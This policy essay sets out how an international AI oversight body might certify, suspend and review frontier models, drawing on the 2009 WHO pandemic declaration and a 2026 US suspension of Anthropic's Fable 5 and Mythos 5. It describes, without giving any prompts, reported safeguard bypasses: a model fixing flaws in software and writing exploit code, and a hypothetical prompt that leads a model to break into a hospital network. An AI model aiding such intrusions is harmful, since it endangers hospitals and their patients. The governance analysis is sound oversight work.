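Appeals, replies to comments and repeat tests all take time, and a newer model may replace a frontier model within a few months. When Anthropic defended its Fable 5 model on 12 June 2026, it compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two weeks later OpenAI was launching GPT-5.6. An appeals panel that spent nine months on a certificate would probably be ruling on a model that hardly anyone still used.

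### The case against heavy procedure

Delay does harm whether or not the model is safe. Suppose the laboratory's model is safe and would sell for six months. Each month of hearings costs the laboratory about a sixth of those sales, and B's hospitals go without a tool that could find holes in their software. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues write in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even a 30-day government review could delay new capabilities for businesses that rely on frontier models but do not build them.

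If a dangerous model is already on sale, delay gives criminals more time to misuse it. Delay also benefits the laboratory, which keeps earning revenue from the model during every adjournment its lawyers obtain.

Hearings also risk leaks, because both sides have to see the trick to argue about whether it bypasses the model's safeguards. If 50 officials, lawyers and experts each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Merely announcing a hearing would alert criminals to a hole in the safeguards and prompt them to look for it before somebody repairs it.

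The 30-day pre-release test that Hassabis proposed would take longer than most of today's voluntary evaluations but less time than many regulatory reviews, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*.

| Procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Proposed pre-release test | Up to 30 days |
| UN Ombudsperson's inquiry into a sanctions listing | About six months, before any extension |
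| FATF evaluation, from the visit to the plenary | At least 27 weeks |
| Writing the EU's code for general-purpose AI | About ten months |
| Basel Committee's revision of its capital rules | Five years |
| Obtaining four EU product standards through the courts | More than five years |
| The Indian fishermen's case against the IFC | Seven years, with no ruling on negligence |

However, few of these procedures would have to delay the release of a finished model. The body can consult on a standard before anybody trains the model, and it can hear appeals while the model is on sale. The objection is strongest against hearings that must finish before the body can release or suspend a particular model, and weak against publishing the assessors' interests, which takes an afternoon.

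### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009 a new strain of influenza was spreading in Mexico and the United States. The World Health Organization (WHO) convened an emergency committee of outside experts, and on 11 June the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared a pandemic. Her declaration activated contracts that some governments had signed to buy vaccine. France ordered 94 million doses, but only about six million people there received the vaccine.

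WHO kept the committee members' names secret, apart from the chair's, to protect them from outside pressure. The virus turned out milder than many had feared, and critics asked who had profited. In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic flu had taken money from companies that made flu drugs. A report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticised WHO's secrecy and the waste of public money. When WHO released the names that August, they showed that several members had declared links with drug or vaccine companies, personally or through their laboratories.

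In May 2011, an independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, the president of the American Institute of Medicine, found no malfeasance and no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for handling conflicts of interest poorly and for using a complicated scale of pandemic phases that took no account of severity. It also criticised WHO for withholding the names of its expert advisers, which was supposed to protect them but had made people suspect them. WHO normally named its advisers once their work was over. The review thought this suited a committee that met for a day, but not one that served for more than a year.

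Chan's decision looks better now than it did in 2010. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed around 284,000 people in its first year. But WHO could have published the names and interests on 11 June 2009 without delaying the declaration.

WHO has since named the members of its emergency committees and published statements after their meetings. In 2013 it simplified its pandemic phases and advised countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments. Amendments that governments adopted in 2024 require the director-general to tell them who sits on an emergency committee as well as what it advised.

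An AI body would have a better reason for secrecy than WHO had, since foreign spies might target anyone who knows how to bypass a model's safeguards. It could keep reviewers' names private during deliberations, then publish them, along with the reviewers' interests, when it announces the decision. If naming a specialist would be dangerous, the body could at least publish that person's interests.

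### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government issued the order that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026. It acted under American law, and no international body took part, although customers around the world lost access.

Fable 5 was Anthropic's public model, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model, offered to a small number of customers with some safeguards removed. On 12 June, days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

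On 26 June the government let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day.

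Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them. TechCentral reports that in one case the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw.

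Outsiders had no way to judge who was right. Lutnick's letter was still not public on 15 June, and Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, noted that most of the known facts came secondhand, often from people with a stake in the dispute. Different reports traced the order to researchers at Amazon, to a British official's remark about progress towards a much broader way round the safeguards, and to fears that a group linked to China had gained access. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the letter relied on two powers, one to control emerging technologies and one concerning diversion to foreign military intelligence. A company would need quite different evidence to answer a charge of weak safeguards than to answer a charge that foreign spies might use its product.

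The reasons for lifting the order were no clearer. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). He also cited a promise by Anthropic to detect and deal with security risks. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos* (2026) points out that neither side described any technical changes. It is therefore unclear whether the models became safer or the government changed its mind.

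Very little review was available while the order was in force. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. A letter of this kind does not require the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Kessler said the government had assessed the risk itself, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such assessments.

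American export rules generally let a company ask the under secretary to reconsider a restriction, but the restriction normally stays in force during the review. Here the under secretary was Kessler, whose boss had signed the letter. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the statute people usually use to challenge agencies in court, though judges can still hear claims that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded his powers.

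Legion, a customer that makes legal software and has Canadian staff, still asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order and block it in the meantime, according to News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, after talks with Anthropic, which was not a party to the lawsuit. Negotiation therefore worked faster than litigation, but it suits a company whose executives can get a meeting at the White House, which Legion or a hospital in C probably could not have done.

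The July hearing met much of Bovens's definition of accountability, but it came after the order had ended. A committee of Congress questioned Kessler in public about the order, and Congress could punish a bad answer by denying the increase his bureau wanted in its enforcement budget, from $122 million to $301 million.

The government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. Hoefer, who otherwise criticizes how it acted, accepts that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But officials would have learned from a short conversation with Anthropic beforehand, if they did not already know, that an order against foreigners would in practice shut out everybody. Anthropic could also have made its point about rival models before millions of people lost a product.

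That point raises a policy question that reviewers should not have to settle during an emergency. Hoefer contrasts two tests for imposing controls. The first restricts a model only if it adds to what an attacker can already do with other models. The second restricts any model with the dangerous capability, whatever else is available. He notes that the second test is easier to administer because officials need not know what every rival model can do. It could also cover nearly every frontier model. An AI body should choose between the tests in its published standard. Otherwise, it might suspend one model while criminals switch to another with the same fault.

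A 30-day test would not have removed the need for an emergency power. Anthropic said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, yet the dispute began within days of the launch. ITPro quotes Hassabis as saying that laboratories would also work with his proposed body on critical vulnerabilities after release. But TechCentral points out that his scheme would leave Washington's export powers intact, so a government that disagreed with the body's decision could still use those powers by sending a letter.

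Those powers also affect schemes that are supposed to be voluntary. On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. By July Kessler was telling Congress that companies knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

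### Acting before the evidence is complete

Let p be the probability that a reported fault is real, H the net daily harm from leaving a faulty model on sale, and L the daily loss from suspending a sound one. Suspending the model is better on average if

pH > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(H + L).

If H is nine times L, the body should suspend the model whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 10%. A body that follows this rule will often suspend sound models. At p = 20%, four in five suspended models would be sound, but suspending them would still be the right decision. The body therefore needs to keep mistaken suspensions short and limit the losses they cause.

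The right answer also changes with time. If three competent teams spend a week trying to reproduce the fault and cannot, p should fall, and an order that made sense at first may no longer be justified.

The threshold depends on whose harm the body counts. If half of H falls on patients in C and the body ignores them, H drops from nine times L to four and a half times L, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%. The body would then leave the model on sale if a report had a 15% chance of being right.

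### Ways to decide quickly and keep control

A provisional certificate lets the laboratory start selling before the assessors have finished. The body might limit it to 90 days and to customers whose identity the laboratory has checked, and require weekly reports of misuse. Similarly, when a medicine meets an urgent need, the EU can authorise it on incomplete data for a year at a time, on condition that the company completes its studies.

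Provisional approvals can be hard to end. In 2011 the American drug regulator gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. The drug did not work in a larger trial reported in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023, partly because its maker contested the withdrawal. A provisional AI certificate should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless the body decides to replace it. The laboratory would then have to ask for a decision and would gain nothing from delay.

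Suspensions should expire as well. A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it for recorded reasons or the other side agrees to a longer period. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general extends them. Renewal can become routine, however, and WHO has kept extending its polio recommendations for more than a decade. Requiring other people to approve each extension and publish new reasons would prevent the official who made the original mistake from simply repeating it.

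Rapid interim review decides what should happen until a court or reviewer can examine the case fully. EU judges ask whether the applicant has an arguable case, whether waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and where the balance of interests lies. In a very urgent case, they can make an order before the other side has replied. Someone reviewing an AI suspension within two days could ask whether the assessors had real evidence, whether the laboratory had a plausible answer, and whether a narrower order would be enough, leaving the question of whether the model was dangerous for the full review. The American government's exemption for trusted partners was such a narrower order, but it took two weeks and covered only Mythos 5.

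A mandatory public review after each emergency decision lets the body act fast but still requires it to explain itself. The treaty should set the date of the review, because officials rarely want an inquiry into an emergency that embarrassed them. The Fineberg review reported 23 months after the WHO declared the H1N1 pandemic, which would be far too slow for AI. Reviewers should also examine serious warnings that the body did not act on.

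### A timetable for suspending the certificate

Suppose the laboratory's model has been on sale in B under a certificate since January 2029. In March, a university working with C's hospital association finds a prompt that bypasses the safeguards. Given that prompt, the model breaks into a copy of an old hospital network.

| Date in 2029 | Action | Control on the body |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 5 March | The university reports the fault in confidence | The body must log the report and reply within a day |
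| Tuesday 6 March | Assessors repeat the attack and succeed in six of ten attempts. They warn the health ministries of B and C | The laboratory sees the transcripts and has until noon the next day to answer |
| Wednesday 7 March | The director suspends the certificate for seven days | A public notice gives the model version, the type of fault and the expiry date, but not the prompt |
| Friday 9 March | Three independent reviewers hear the laboratory and the association in private | The reviewers can cancel or narrow the order. They let hospital security teams in B keep using the model |
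| Wednesday 14 March | The reviewers extend the order for 21 days because the laboratory has no repair yet | They publish new reasons, their names and their interests |
| Wednesday 28 March | The laboratory submits a repair, and a second team attacks it with new prompts | The team did not work on the original certificate |
| Wednesday 4 April | The repair passes. The order ends, and the body issues a 90-day provisional certificate | The laboratory must report misuse every week |
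| Monday 4 June | An outside team publishes its review | It asks why the original test missed the fault, as well as whether the suspension was fair |
| Tuesday 3 July | The provisional certificate lapses unless the body has issued a full one | The body must give reasons either way |

The suspension lasts 28 days, ten days longer than the American controls did. But the laboratory can respond to the evidence before the order takes effect, and an independent reviewer examines the case two days after it does. C's health ministry gets its warning on the second day.

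The assessors might have failed to repeat the attack on 6 March. If the prompt works in only 2% of attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, so ten failures would not show that the university was wrong. In that case, the director should keep testing and send any decision not to suspend the model to the same reviewers. Otherwise the laboratory would get an independent check on every suspension, but C's hospitals would get none on a refusal to suspend.

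This timetable would be expensive, because the body would need reviewers on call who already had security clearance from both A and B. B's law would also have to stop existing customers from using a suspended model, or a criminal who had subscribed in February could keep using it. The timetable works only for a model that stays on the laboratory's own computers. As TechCentral points out, no authority can recall a model once its developer publishes the weights. An open model therefore needs a longer test before release.

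### Different safeguards for different mistakes

If the university's report had been wrong, the laboratory would have lost four weeks of sales and could have calculated the loss. Deadlines, a duty to give reasons and quick review suit this kind of mistake. Compensation might help too. American courts usually require a party seeking an interim injunction to post security in case the injunction proves unjustified. The AI body could pay limited compensation from the levy on laboratories, but full compensation might make the director afraid to suspend anything.

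Deadlines don't help C if the body wrongly approves a model, and they may make wrongful approvals more likely by rushing the assessors. The body would instead need a duty to investigate credible warnings from anyone, including people in countries that never joined. It should also re-test a random tenth of the models it has approved, because complaints would mostly reveal wrongful refusals.

The treaty also has to specify what happens if the body misses the 30-day deadline. American drug law uses two defaults. A company can usually begin human trials of a new drug 30 days after applying unless the regulator objects, but it cannot put the drug on general sale until the regulator has approved it. If a missed deadline counted as approval of an AI model, a laboratory could submit muddled documents, answer questions slowly and wait for day 31. But the body could keep a safe model out of B by doing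 nothing if a missed deadline counted as refusal.

The body could pause the deadline while it waited for information the laboratory was required to provide. If the body still missed the deadline and had found nothing dangerous, the laboratory would receive a provisional certificate that limited who could use the model. If the assessors had found an unexplained dangerous result, the model would stay off the market, and the laboratory could put its case to the independent reviewers within a week.
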